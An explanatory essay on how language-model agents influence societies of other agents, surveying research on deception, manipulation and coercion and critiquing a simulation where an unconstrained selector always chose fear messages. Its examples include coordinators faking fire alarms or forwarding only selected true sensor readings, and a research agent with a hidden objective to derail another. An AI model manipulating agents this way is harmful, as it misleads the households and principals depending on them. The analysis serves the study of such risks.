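# Manipulation and loss of autonomy when language models influence societies of agents

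## Societies of language-model agents and how one agent influences others

A language-model agent is a program built around a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text. The program gives the model a goal, some memory and ways to act, and the model reads messages and chooses what to do. When several agents interact, what one writes can change what the others do. Researchers study this influence because it can lead a group to cooperate, and because it can do so through fear, false claims or pressure.

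Suppose two neighbourhoods of forty households each have their own small electricity grid, and each household has an agent that decides whether to cut its power use on a hot evening. In both neighbourhoods, demand will slightly exceed what the line can carry between six and eight o'clock, and a language model that coordinates the agents writes to them about it. The first coordinator sends the real forecast and explains that the line will cope if most homes wait until eight to charge their cars. The second falsely claims that the transformer is about to catch fire and that any home still drawing power will be to blame. In each neighbourhood, thirty-two of the forty agents cut back and the line copes. The cooperation rate is 80% in both, so it doesn't show that one coordinator's message was false.

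The difference comes out on an evening with power to spare. An honest coordinator then has no shortage to report, and the cars charge as usual. The fire alarm works as well as ever. So the alarmed agents had lost something even on the evening when holding back was sensible, because their choice no longer depended on the state of the grid or on what their households needed. (Whether a program can feel fear is a separate matter. Alarming text can change its choice either way.)

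The case is invented, but its setting comes from *LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids*, in which De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) simulate a language model that sends such requests to households that both produce and consume electricity.

### Where agents meet

People already send agents to bargain for them. In *Project Deal*, a trial inside Anthropic, the company's model Claude asked each participant what to sell, at what price and how. Agents based on these interviews then posted listings, haggled and closed deals with one another on Slack. According to Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace*, the trial involved 69 employees with $100 each, and the agents struck 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval. In some runs, a smaller model, Haiku, represented some participants and the larger Opus represented the others.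 The people with Haiku got worse deals and did not seem to notice.

In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees chatted briefly with agents about their taste in books, then sent the agents to trade books. When each agent and its person ranked the same ten books, they agreed on the order of 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls that surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation. It also means an agent can enter a negotiation with little information about what its person wants, and so presumably with little to weigh against another agent's pitch.

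Agents also share work. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes products in which one agent hands parts of a task to subagents that run in parallel. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, built two test settings where agents interact as equals. In one, two assistants negotiate a meeting time for different users. In the other, two research agents share a forum, a leaderboard and a file store, and one has a hidden objective of drawing the other into an unproductive line of research.

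Debate between models is a third setting, where several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, De Curtò and de Zarzà cite work in which such exchanges improved factual accuracy. The same exchanges can also spread confident mistakes.

Researchers also build societies of agents to study them. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, five agents fish one lake for twelve months. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses permanently if it falls below 5 tons. When the lake holds 100 tons, the agents can therefore take ten tons each and find it full again the next month. If they take three quarters of the stock every month, it collapses within half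 a year. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishery with models from 2023 and 2024. The larger models sustained the stock without help. Smaller ones failed unless the prompt included a sentence telling them that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. That sentence is true in the simulated world, and an agent can check it against the rules, so this is one of the clearest examples in the literature of influencing agents by giving them a good reason. The evidence is thin, since the replication used only three runs per set-up. Curvo and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in one group and concluded that the strong ones could lead the weak ones to show similar restraint.

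Language models can influence cooperation without anyone intending it, because agents post and reply among people online and people ask models what to think of one another. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person, and asked whether the helper or refuser deserved a good reputation. The models mostly agreed when the person in need had a good reputation but differed when that person had a bad one. Pires and colleagues then tested various rules of judgement in a mathematical model of a population where reputations decide who gets help. Cooperation was about 96% under a rule that gives a good reputation to those who refuse to help people with bad reputations and a bad one to those who help them. It was about 24% under a rule that gives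 a bad reputation to anyone who deals with such people, whether they help or refuse. These percentages describe the mathematical population, not any group of real people, but they show how much a rule of judgement could matter if many people adopted it from the same few language models.

The term "influencer" is narrower and refers to an agent or system that sends messages *meant* to change what others believe or do. The target is the agent or person it tries to influence. The influencer may be part of the group, like the research agent with the hidden objective, or outside it, like the coordinators of the two neighbourhoods.

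### The prisoner's dilemma, networks and hubs

Most of the simulations measure cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other agent does (5 against 3 if it cooperates, 1 against 0 if it defects), so two agents who each follow their own interest get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, since 5 and 0 average only 2.5. In the neighbourhoods, an agent defects by charging the car at seven and leaving the others to protect the line.

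De Curtò and de Zarzà cite studies in which language models tended to cooperate, including one in which several model families cooperated more often than humans do. A high cooperation rate among language-model agents in this game may therefore have little to do with an influencer, so an experiment needs a comparison group that receives no messages to show whether the messages had any effect.

In a society, each agent plays with its neighbours on a network, a map of who deals with whom, and adds up the points from all its links. In some networks, agents have fairly similar numbers of links. Other networks grow as each newcomer links to a few existing agents, favouring those that already have many links. Agents that gain many links early become hubs, with far more links than most.

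Hubs matter for cooperation because agents copy success. A standard rule for this gives the chance that agent *o* takes over the strategy of its neighbour *z* as

1 / (1 + exp[−κ(π_z − π_o)]),

where π stands for the points each has earned and κ for how strongly agents respond to the gap. Equal earnings give a chance of 50%. Take a hub with twenty neighbours, fifteen of them cooperating, next to an agent with three links that earns 15 points, the most it can. If the hub cooperates it earns 45. With κ at 0.1, the gap of 30 points makes the small agent about 95% likely to copy it. A defecting hub would earn even more at first, 80 points, and its neighbours would copy that too. But once all twenty have followed, the defecting hub is down to 20 points, while a cooperating hub with twenty followers earns 60. Defection at a hub destroys the income that made it worth copying, and cooperation there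 keeps itself going.

This is the usual explanation for Santos and Pacheco's 2005 finding that networks with hubs can favour cooperation, but it does not hold for every game. Hauert and Doebeli showed in 2004 that network structure can hold back cooperation in the snowdrift game, where an agent facing a defector still does better to cooperate (two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and shovelling alone is better than staying stuck). Hubs also make earnings more unequal. De Curtò and de Zarzà measured this in simulations of forty agents using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents earn the same and approaches 1 when one agent takes everything. It was 0.236 on a "small-world" network, where agents have similar numbers of links, and 0.420 on a network with hubs. Part of that gap arises because agents with more links play more games.

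De Curtò, de Zarzà and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM narratives to parameterized cooperation policies in multi-agent systems*, compared messages aimed at different parts of a network. The cooperation rate was 0.828 when the messages targeted hubs, 0.783 when they targeted random agents and 0.779 when they targeted the periphery. Influence spread outward from hubs but mostly stayed local when peripheral agents were targeted. Changing the theme of the message changed the rate by at most 0.7 percentage points.

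The "agents" in that study, however, are numerical and don't read any messages. A language model chooses the theme, strength and targets of each campaign, and a formula then converts the influence each agent has accumulated into a probability of cooperating. De Curtò and colleagues also fixed in advance how much each theme would multiply the dose, between 1.05 and 1.20, so the small effect of wording largely reflects their choice of values. The advantage of hubs also depends on their assumption about how influence flows along links. Experiments with language models as the targets are needed to test whether agents that read their messages respond in the same way.

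### Four kinds of influence

On the hot evening, one household's agent might try to get another's to hold back in any of these ways:

| Kind | How it works | Example message |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | It changes a belief or choice through information, argument or framing. | "The forecast puts us 6% over the limit from six to eight. If you charge after eight, we stay under it." |
| Manipulation | It gets round or weakens the target's ability to reason. | "Never mind the forecast. A decent neighbour wouldn't need to look. Yes or no, ten seconds." |
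| Deception | It causes a false belief. | "The transformer at the end of the street is already on fire." (It is not.) |
| Coercion | It threatens or imposes a cost. | "Hold back tonight, or I report your household to the grid operator as unreliable." |

The persuasive message gives the target figures it can check and reject if they are wrong. The manipulative message contains no lie, but works by making the target feel ashamed and rushed, and sending it forty times would add fatigue. Coercion can leave the target's reasoning intact. It makes refusing worse for the target, which may then correctly conclude that giving in would harm it less than a bad report.

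Smith and colleagues use three of these categories, persuasion, deception and coercion, and define them by how each shapes the target's decision. They count manipulation among the techniques of persuasion. This works for scoring transcripts, but it puts the first two messages in the table in the same category, and philosophical accounts of manipulation are largely meant to distinguish them. They argue that an agent can be coerced even if it feels nothing, because it has tasks to complete, tools it depends on and scores to keep up, and a threat to any of these gives it a motive to comply.

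Real messages combine different kinds of influence. Smith and colleagues note that a threat may work better with a justification that helps the target rationalise giving in. The alarm in the second neighbourhood was a deception about the transformer, and it may also have been manipulation if the talk of fire and blame kept the agents from checking.

### From raising cooperation to judging it

The first question in this line of research was whether language models could raise cooperation at all. In *LLM-Driven Social Influence for Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems* (IEEE Access, 2025), De Curtò i Díaz and de Zarzà i Cubero, the same two researchers under their fuller names, proposed that models could spread narratives that lead agents towards cooperative behaviour, such as moving back to depopulated rural areas. In their simulations, influence closely followed network position, with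 a correlation of 0.969 between how central an agent was and how influence propagated. This is roughly what one would expect if influence travels along links. Average influence rose from about 0.05–0.06 in the early steps to 0.08–0.09 later. They presented the method as a cheap and scalable alternative to conventional policy. They also described the influence as "subtle", which might be a selling point in a public campaign, though several philosophers consider hidden influence the defining feature of manipulation.

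In later work, De Curtò and colleagues had the language model fill in a structured plan instead of writing free text, and cooperation rose from 0.760 to 0.826. Most of the gain came from targeting well-connected agents. Under stable conditions, a simple hand-written rule with the same settings did as well as the language model. The model was significantly better than a frozen rule only when the network was rewired midway.

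In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) ask whether cooperation won in this way is acceptable. They note that such studies usually measure success by the cooperation rate alone, and they ask what a high rate might conceal. They call a stable state of high cooperation sustained by manipulation a "manipulative equilibrium". Its stability is a large part of the problem, because an operator who watches only the cooperation rate sees a policy that works and has no reason to change it. To test whether a system that optimizes only that rate would end up in such a state, they simulated eighty agents and let a selector choose between messages based on fear and messages based on moral appeal.

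## What makes influence manipulative, and what autonomy can be lost

Calling a state of high cooperation a "manipulative equilibrium" requires knowing which messages manipulate, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, starts from ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure, heightening a fear and making someone doubt their own judgment. Some tactics mislead the target, while others put pressure on a target who understands what is happening, so a definition that covers one group tends to exclude the other.

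### Hidden influence, faulty states and indifference

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target is unaware of how someone is steering their decision and could not easily find out. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* they apply this definition to online services that covertly exploit weaknesses in how people decide. It also covers a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate to get a patient to agree to an operation. The two rates are equivalent, but some evidence suggests that patients agree more often when they hear the first, and a patient who doesn't know this can't correct for it. The definition distinguishes manipulation from argument and threats, which people usually notice.

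However, some manipulation is open. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, uses Anne Barnhill's example of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk also points out that hidden influence need not be manipulative. For example, a patient may be unaware of what a nurse does during an operation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that if the daughter can't resist the guilt, her father has coerced her, and if she can resist but gives in, she has acted on a bad reason. This saves the definition by excluding nagging, peer pressure and guilt, which people commonly have in mind when they complain of manipulation. It would also exclude a coordinator that openly shames forty households every evening.

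Noggle proposed in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for such attitudes. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Iago manipulates Othello in all three ways. An open guilt trip is also manipulation on this account if the guilt is excessive.

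Nagging is harder to explain as causing a false belief or a misplaced emotion, since a parent who finally buys a teenager the phone may have neither. Noggle's newer "Mistake Account" treats giving in to pressure as a different kind of mistake, acting against one's own better judgment. Some parents may make that mistake, but others could soundly judge that buying the phone is better than another month of nagging. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum raise a different objection, using a case in which you plan an evening of drinking that you agree is a bad idea, and your friends secretly arrange for you to come across articles on the calories in alcohol. You end up better informed and stay sober, yet you would feel manipulated if you found out.

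Supporters of this approach also disagree about which standard determines what counts as faulty. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own view, while others use an objective standard. The choice matters when a coordinator with a broken sensor passes on a wrong forecast in good faith, because it has given the households a good reason in its own view but not necessarily by an objective standard. If the influencer is a language model, however, its own view may be hard to establish.

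On Klenk's account, a manipulator chooses a method of influence without caring whether it shows the target any reasons for doing what the manipulator wants. Klenk first called this carelessness, but *Rethinking Manipulation* changes the term to "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan thoroughly. One of his examples is a person who shares fake news to show which group they belong to. This isn't quite deception, because the person may not care whether anyone believes the story, but they also didn't choose the story to give readers reasons.

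This account suits systems that pick messages by their results. If a coordinator sends whichever text produced the most cooperation last time, it chooses without regard to whether the text gives households a reason. But the account may cover too much. People dress well for an interview to make an impression, although one day's clothes are little evidence of what they are usually like. The encyclopedia uses this example against definitions that count all non-rational influence as manipulation, and the example seems to count against the indifference account too. The account also gives an odd result when the true forecast happens to score best. The coordinator sends it with the same indifference, so its influence counts as manipulative even though every household has received a good reason. That seems harsh, but the arrangement does have a real weakness, because households get the truth only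 as long as it scores best.

### The four criteria for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about systems that manipulate people even though no designer wanted them to. It examines four criteria for manipulation (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and how one might measure each, but doesn't offer a single definition.

A system has an incentive to change something if the change would raise its reward in training. To look for incentives, Carroll and colleagues suggest drawing a causal diagram from the system's actions to its score. If a path runs through some variable, the system has an incentive to control that variable. For the coordinator the path is

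message → households' beliefs → number of homes that cut back → score,

so it has an incentive to change what the households believe. But the diagram is the same for the honest coordinator and the one that raises false alarms. An incentive therefore tells an evaluator where manipulation could arise, and other evidence has to show whether it did.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. When a person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. The father's guilt trip is again an awkward case. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) therefore treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. Covertness is also hard to measure by asking people whether they noticed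 anything, because the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

Judging harm requires comparing how someone fares with how they would have fared otherwise, and that alternative can be chosen in several ways. A recommender system could be compared with a random feed, a competitor's product or no platform at all. The coordinator's false fire alarm raises the same difficulty. On a night of real shortage, it leaves the neighbourhood better off than silence would have, but no better off than the honest forecast would have, and it leaves forty agents believing something untrue.

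Carroll and colleagues treat a system as intending a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition doesn't require a conscious mind. They also report a stricter one by Henry Ashton, based on criminal law, with four conditions: the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to check in a language model because its picture of the world is implicit in its internal workings.

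A more practical test is to change what an action achieves and see whether the system adapts. Suppose the household agents gain access to the transformer's temperature and stop responding to fire warnings. If the coordinator then switches to another message that restores cooperation, it was probably using the warnings for their effect. If it keeps warning of fire, it may just be repeating a pattern from its training data.

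### Whether manipulation needs intent

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation has to be intentional. People accept, they argue, that much of what shapes their decisions escapes notice, but they don't expect someone to be secretly meddling. Carroll and colleagues give a technical reason for requiring intent. A system that tries out random actions during training may once produce a covert, harmful message. If intent weren't required, this accident would count as manipulation even if the system never did it again. Intent also matters in law, because the EU's AI Act prohibits the purposeful use of manipulative techniques, and Franklin and colleagues use intent to separate such use from incidental effects.

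By contrast, Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator only has to want the other person to do something and be reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, which seems to be the point of giving them, although Joan isn't conscious of this aim. Young children can also manipulate people before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories require.

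The encyclopedia applies the dispute to an algorithm that tries out layouts and notifications and keeps the ones that increase purchases. It could end up with a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. Some philosophers say that such a system manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like". *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a system can have an intention to manipulate through its designer, but concedes that this becomes complicated when the system acts autonomously. As an alternative, it proposes asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence law.

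Part of the disagreement over intent goes away once we specify what the word "manipulation" is for. Intent adds nothing to a description of what happened to the target, since a household agent that acts on a false fire alarm is in the same position whether the coordinator planned the alarm or stumbled on it. Intent is more useful for prediction, because a system that adapts its messages to their effect will probably find another trick when the first one fails. As for blame, Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for making systems safe, whatever one says about the system's intent.

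### Process harm and outcome harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of effects on people, distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to subvert the target's ability to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the target believes or does and that change goes against the target's interests.

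Process harm can therefore occur without a bad outcome in two ways. The attempt may fail, as when a chatbot invents a deadline to sell an investment and the customer doesn't believe it. Or it may succeed and benefit the target. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. She is better off, but it still seems that he should have used an honest method if he had one. Honest influence can also lead to bad outcomes, as when a careful forecast turns out to be wrong and forty households sit in the heat unnecessarily.

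The distinction affects what regulators and developers look for. The AI Act's ban applies only to techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Before releasing a model, however, developers can mainly observe its behavior, so Akbulut and colleagues also want to count attempts.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as *always* causing process harm, rather than showing that it does. Some philosophers would reject this definition. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, since people constantly use it in small ways to calm one another's insecurities and smooth over awkwardness. Sophie Gibert thinks that when manipulation is wrong, it is always because it violates some other right. Most philosophers hold an intermediate view, that there is a presumption against manipulation which other considerations can sometimes defeat or outweigh. For example,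 a captured terrorist who knows where the bomb is has little ground for complaint if an interrogator tricks her into revealing it.

Akbulut and colleagues separate manipulation from other persuasion by its effect on epistemic integrity, the degree to which someone forms beliefs from true information by sound reasoning. Either the information or the reasoning can fail without the other. The households that believed in the fire may have reasoned soundly from a false report, while those that a coordinator shames into a ten-second decision may hold no false belief but have had no time to think.

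### What a person can lose

On one influential view of personal autonomy, people act autonomously when they act on motives they endorse on reflection. Harry Frankfurt set out the underlying idea in 1971 using the example of two drug addicts. Both want the drug, but one also wants to be rid of that desire, and if he takes the drug anyway, he acts against his own will. Hidden influence is troubling on this view because people can't reflect on an influence they don't know about.

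But manipulation can also produce the endorsement. Someone whose partner has spent years persuading her that her judgment is worthless may, on careful reflection, endorse leaving every decision to him. To rule out such cases, Gerald Dworkin required that the reflection itself be free of manipulation. This is sensible, but it means we need an account of manipulation before we can say who is autonomous.

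Relational accounts, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought together in *Relational Autonomy* (2000), start from people's relationships. Paul Benson holds that autonomy requires a sense of being competent to answer for one's own choices, and other people can destroy that sense. Marina Oshana goes further and requires real options and a social position in which others don't dominate the person. On her view, a wife who sincerely endorses obeying her husband still lacks autonomy if she could not safely refuse. Critics such as John Christman object that this denies people autonomy because of the way of life they value.

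When a language model influences a whole population, people can lose autonomy in a way that relational accounts include but reflective endorsement can miss. Suppose one model advises everyone in a town, and people's neighbours mostly repeat its advice. Each person might endorse every choice they make and still have lost the chance to hear an independent opinion. Interviewing any one resident would not reveal that loss.

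One can also doubt that manipulation reduces autonomy at all. Sarah Buss points out that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make a choice, so they don't take the choice away. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so a claim of lost autonomy needs empirical testing. Others reply that false beliefs make people worse at reaching the ends they have chosen, and that this is a loss of autonomy in a reasonable sense. Klenk and Hancock's point still applies to any experiment on influence, because a researcher who finds manipulative messages has not yet measured their effect on anyone's autonomy.

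### What an artificial agent can lose

When researchers say that a language-model agent has lost autonomy, they could mean that it no longer acts on its own goals, that it no longer serves its principal (the person or organisation it works for), or that someone has wronged the agent itself. These claims need different evidence.

*Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) describes an artificial agent that adopts another's goal only if doing so helps it achieve one of its own. Others can give it a new goal only by changing its beliefs, and it checks each proposed belief before accepting it. Autonomy of belief thus protects autonomy of goals. But because the agent's goals depend on its beliefs, a deceiver can manipulate it. If it accepts a false report of a fire, for example, it will cut its power use while still pursuing its original goal.

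Language-model agents only partly fit this description. Their goals usually come from a principal's instructions, so an agent's "own" goals can only be the ones it had before the influencer's message arrived. The checks are also weaker, because a model receives both its principal's instructions and other agents' messages as text, and it can wrongly obey a command in a message. In that case the influencer has changed the goal directly, without having to change any belief.

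Philosophers dispute whether such systems have justified beliefs. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) set that dispute aside in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* and consider what the systems do, including whether their outputs reliably track the truth. A household agent's epistemic integrity can likewise be understood as whether its statements and choices would have been different if the state of the grid had been different.

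An agent's independence is separate from how faithfully it serves its principal. The research agent with a hidden objective in the last section resists outside influence very well but is disloyal to the people it works for. An agent that defers to its principal on everything has few goals of its own but may serve that person well. If an influencer turns a household's agent against the household's wishes, the people in the house have lost some control over their own affairs, whatever is true of the agent's inner life.

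It is much less certain that an agent has interests of its own. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argue that some language agents have beliefs and desires, and that on several leading theories this is enough for things to go well or badly for them. Long, Sebo and colleagues, in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), claim more cautiously that there is a realistic possibility of conscious or robustly agentic systems in the near future. If either claim is right, thwarting an agent's goals by trickery could wrong the agent.

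There are good reasons to hesitate before giving an agent's autonomy moral weight of its own. Smith and colleagues argue that a threat to an agent's score may change its behavior without anyone suffering. Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong because it treats a person as a device to operate, which presupposes that the target is more than a device. If an agent's autonomy had such weight, its owner would also need a justification for rewriting its goals during routine maintenance, and few people believe that today.

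The strongest case for protecting the autonomy of present-day agents therefore concerns people. An agent that any skilled message can redirect represents people poorly, and a population of such agents will repeat one influencer's mistakes. The word "autonomy" can obscure this concern for people. In simulations where each agent is a row of numbers, a falling autonomy score is a change in a variable in a formula. It matters morally only to the extent that the formula resembles what happens to people or to the agents that act for them.

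### An influencer that says only true things

Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop you boarding a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. An invented version for the neighbourhood makes the effect easy to calculate.

Suppose ten sensors measure the load on the grid. On a night of shortage each one has a two-thirds chance of reading "high", and on a normal night a one-third chance, independently of the others. A high reading therefore doubles the odds of a shortage and a low reading halves them. If a household agent starts at even odds and sees every reading, its odds of a shortage are

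2^(number of high readings − number of low readings).

Tonight three sensors read high and seven read low, which gives odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%. The coordinator forwards only the three high readings. An agent that assumes these are all the readings calculates odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%, and turns off its air conditioning.

Suppose the agent knows that the coordinator forwards three high readings whenever it has them. At least three sensors will read high on 99.7% of shortage nights, but also on 70% of normal nights, so the message is weak evidence and the agent should raise its estimate of a shortage from 50% to only about 59%. It reaches 89% instead only when it doesn't know how the coordinator selects readings.

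This message is manipulative under all three accounts. The rule for selecting the readings is hidden, the household ends up with a false belief, and the coordinator chose the readings for their effect. Under the four criteria, the incentive and covertness are clear, and the harm is that the household endures a hot evening for nothing. One could test for intent by checking whether the coordinator would switch to low readings if those saved more power.

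The accounts diverge when the details change. If the coordinator announces that it only forwards high readings, the influence is no longer hidden. But an agent that doesn't correct for this will still end up near 89%, and its belief can still be faulty under Noggle's account. On a night when eight sensors read high, the same three-reading message leads to a true belief, so it passes a test of truth alone. It still fails under Klenk's account because the coordinator would have sent the same message on a normal night, which is the same fault the fire alarm had.

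The coordinator's omissions can't be defended just by saying that every message leaves something out. A similar defence fails in the encyclopedia's example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid some bumping, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes.

Selective reporting of true facts is also easy to misclassify. Carroll and colleagues say a message without falsehoods can be deceptive if the sender intends it to cause a belief that the sender thinks is false. Smith and colleagues define deception as introducing false inputs, and their automated graders flag a claim as false when the documents in the scenario contradict it. No document contradicts the three readings, so the coordinator's message would probably pass as persuasion. It would also get a perfect score on any measure of integrity that checks only whether each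 statement is true. To catch the omission, an evaluator has to compare the three readings the coordinator sent with the ten it had.

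## A simulated society steered toward cooperation

In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, de Curtò and de Zarzà let one selector pursue cooperation by any means, put two others under rules, and compare the resulting populations on a score meant to detect cooperation achieved through manipulation. The selector without rules chose fear every time, and it produced the most cooperation and the lowest score. How strongly these results support conclusions about manipulation depends on where each number in the simulation comes from.

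### From a policy to a decision

The society has eighty agents on a network with hubs, in which each agent forms three links when it joins. The agents are again numerical and read no messages. Each has a disposition to cooperate, *p*, which starts at 0.42 on average, and a susceptibility to influence, *s*, which averages 0.55. Each also has an exposure, *e*, which measures the accumulated influence that hasn't worn off and can't exceed 5.

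A run lasts 100 steps. Every ten steps, the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct receives a summary of the population, including its average disposition and exposure, and proposes an influence policy. A policy is a short form with fields for the theme, the kind of claim (factual, exaggerated or misleading), the intensity from 0 to 1, the timing and the part of the network to target. The program adds variants of this proposal and some deliberately manipulative policies to make a pool of six candidates. One of three selectors then chooses which to deploy:

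- The *unconstrained* selector takes the candidate with the highest expected boost to cooperation.
- The *filter-only* selector rejects any candidate that uses fear, makes exaggerated or misleading claims, or has an intensity above 0.80. It then takes the most intense candidate left.
- The *governed* selector applies the same filter, then weighs each remaining candidate's expected boost against penalties for intensity, manipulation risk and pressure on autonomy. It also favours policies whose stated justification matches their content.

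The chosen policy adds a dose to the exposure of 12% of the agents. Exposure then fades by 6% per step and spreads to neighbours. In the governed condition, the program multiplies each dose by 0.70 and raises the fading rate by 3 percentage points.

At every step, each agent cooperates with probability

P = σ(−0.25 + 2.1*p* + 0.85*es*),

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)) converts any number into a probability. For an average agent with no exposure, the sum in brackets is −0.25 + 2.1 × 0.42 = 0.632, so it cooperates about 65% of the time. All three conditions do start near that rate. If the agent's exposure rises to 1.235, the last term adds 0.85 × 1.235 × 0.55 = 0.577, and the probability becomes 77%. The formula contains no points earned and no neighbours' choices. An agent in it doesn't weigh whether cooperating pays.

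The same product of exposure and susceptibility determines the autonomy score:

A = 1 − 0.18*q*, where *q* is the average of *es* over all agents.

If every agent had the average susceptibility and an exposure of 1.235, *q* would be 0.68 and the population would score 0.88. Even if every agent had the maximum exposure of 5, the score would be about 0.5.

The Ethical Cooperation Score combines four numbers between 0 and 1:

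ECS = C × A × I × F,

where C is the cooperation rate, A is autonomy, I is epistemic integrity and F is fairness between hubs and the periphery. De Curtò and de Zarzà multiply the terms because they don't want a high value on one to make up for a low value on another. In their example, a population with cooperation of 0.90 and autonomy of 0.70 scores below one with 0.77 and 0.98. With the other terms equal, the products are 0.63 and 0.75.

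### What the three selectors produced

These are averages over the last fifteen steps of one run in each condition:

| Measure | Governed | Filter only | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.873 |
| Autonomy | 0.985 | 0.960 | 0.867 |
| Integrity | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Fairness | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.888 |
| ECS | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.645 |
| Average exposure | 0.135 | 0.370 | 1.235 |

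The unconstrained selector has the lowest ECS, 13% below the governed selector's, though an operator who looked only at the first row would choose it. De Curtò and de Zarzà report the same ECS gap as a 14.9% improvement from governance. The unconstrained selector chose a fear policy in all ten deployments, while the other two chose a moral appeal in all ten.

It also aimed every deployment at hubs. The gap in exposure between hubs and the periphery averaged 0.493 and peaked at 0.93. The average gap was 0.165 with the filter alone and 0.082 under governance. Hubs did not cooperate noticeably more than other agents as a result. The formula predicts that an exposure gap of 0.493 produces a difference in cooperation of only two or three percentage points, which is too small to see when the cooperation gap fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.13. The unfairness in this simulation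 is therefore in who receives the influence.

Governance looks less fair by a relative measure. The governed population received much less influence, but it was distributed more unequally, with a Gini coefficient of exposure of 0.254, compared with 0.198 in the unconstrained condition. Which condition is better for hubs depends on whether one cares about the size of the gap in exposure or about each agent's share.

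De Curtò and de Zarzà repeated the experiment with five random seeds, each of which gives a different network and different agents. The three conditions kept their original order on every measure. Average ECS was 0.737 for governed, 0.726 for filter-only and 0.650 for unconstrained. They say that all fifteen values from the original run lie within the replication's 95% confidence intervals, but eight fall outside, most by a tiny amount. The largest miss is the unconstrained autonomy score, which was 0.867 in the original run, against a replication average of 0.892 and an interval of 0.877 to 0.905. The original run therefore overstates the usual loss of autonomy by the paper's own measure.

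The Mann–Whitney test compares each governed run with each unconstrained run and counts how often the governed one scores higher. The governed run scored higher in all 25 pairs for ECS, autonomy, integrity and fairness. With five runs on each side, that gives the smallest *p*-value the test can return, 2/252 or 0.0079. De Curtò and de Zarzà made fifteen comparisons and applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each *p*-value by the number of comparisons. That raises 0.0079 to 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so no difference could have been significant after the correction, however large it was.

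They rely instead on Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation between runs. It was 4.9 for ECS and 10.7 for autonomy, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. These values show that the simulation reliably gives different outputs under different settings, but not that the difference matters. Runs of one program with fixed formulas vary little, and dividing by a small variation gives a large *d*. The effect was much weaker between governed and filter-only, with a *d* of 1.0 and an uncorrected *p*-value of 0.22.

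### How much rests on the constant 0.18

Multiplying the component scores in the table gives an ECS of 0.741 for the governed condition (0.770 × 0.985 × 0.995 × 0.982) and 0.645 for the unconstrained one (0.873 × 0.867 × 0.959 × 0.888). Without autonomy, the second number in each product, the values are about 0.752 and 0.743, and the governed condition's lead shrinks from 0.096 to 0.009. On the five-seed averages, the lead shrinks from 0.087 to about 0.016.

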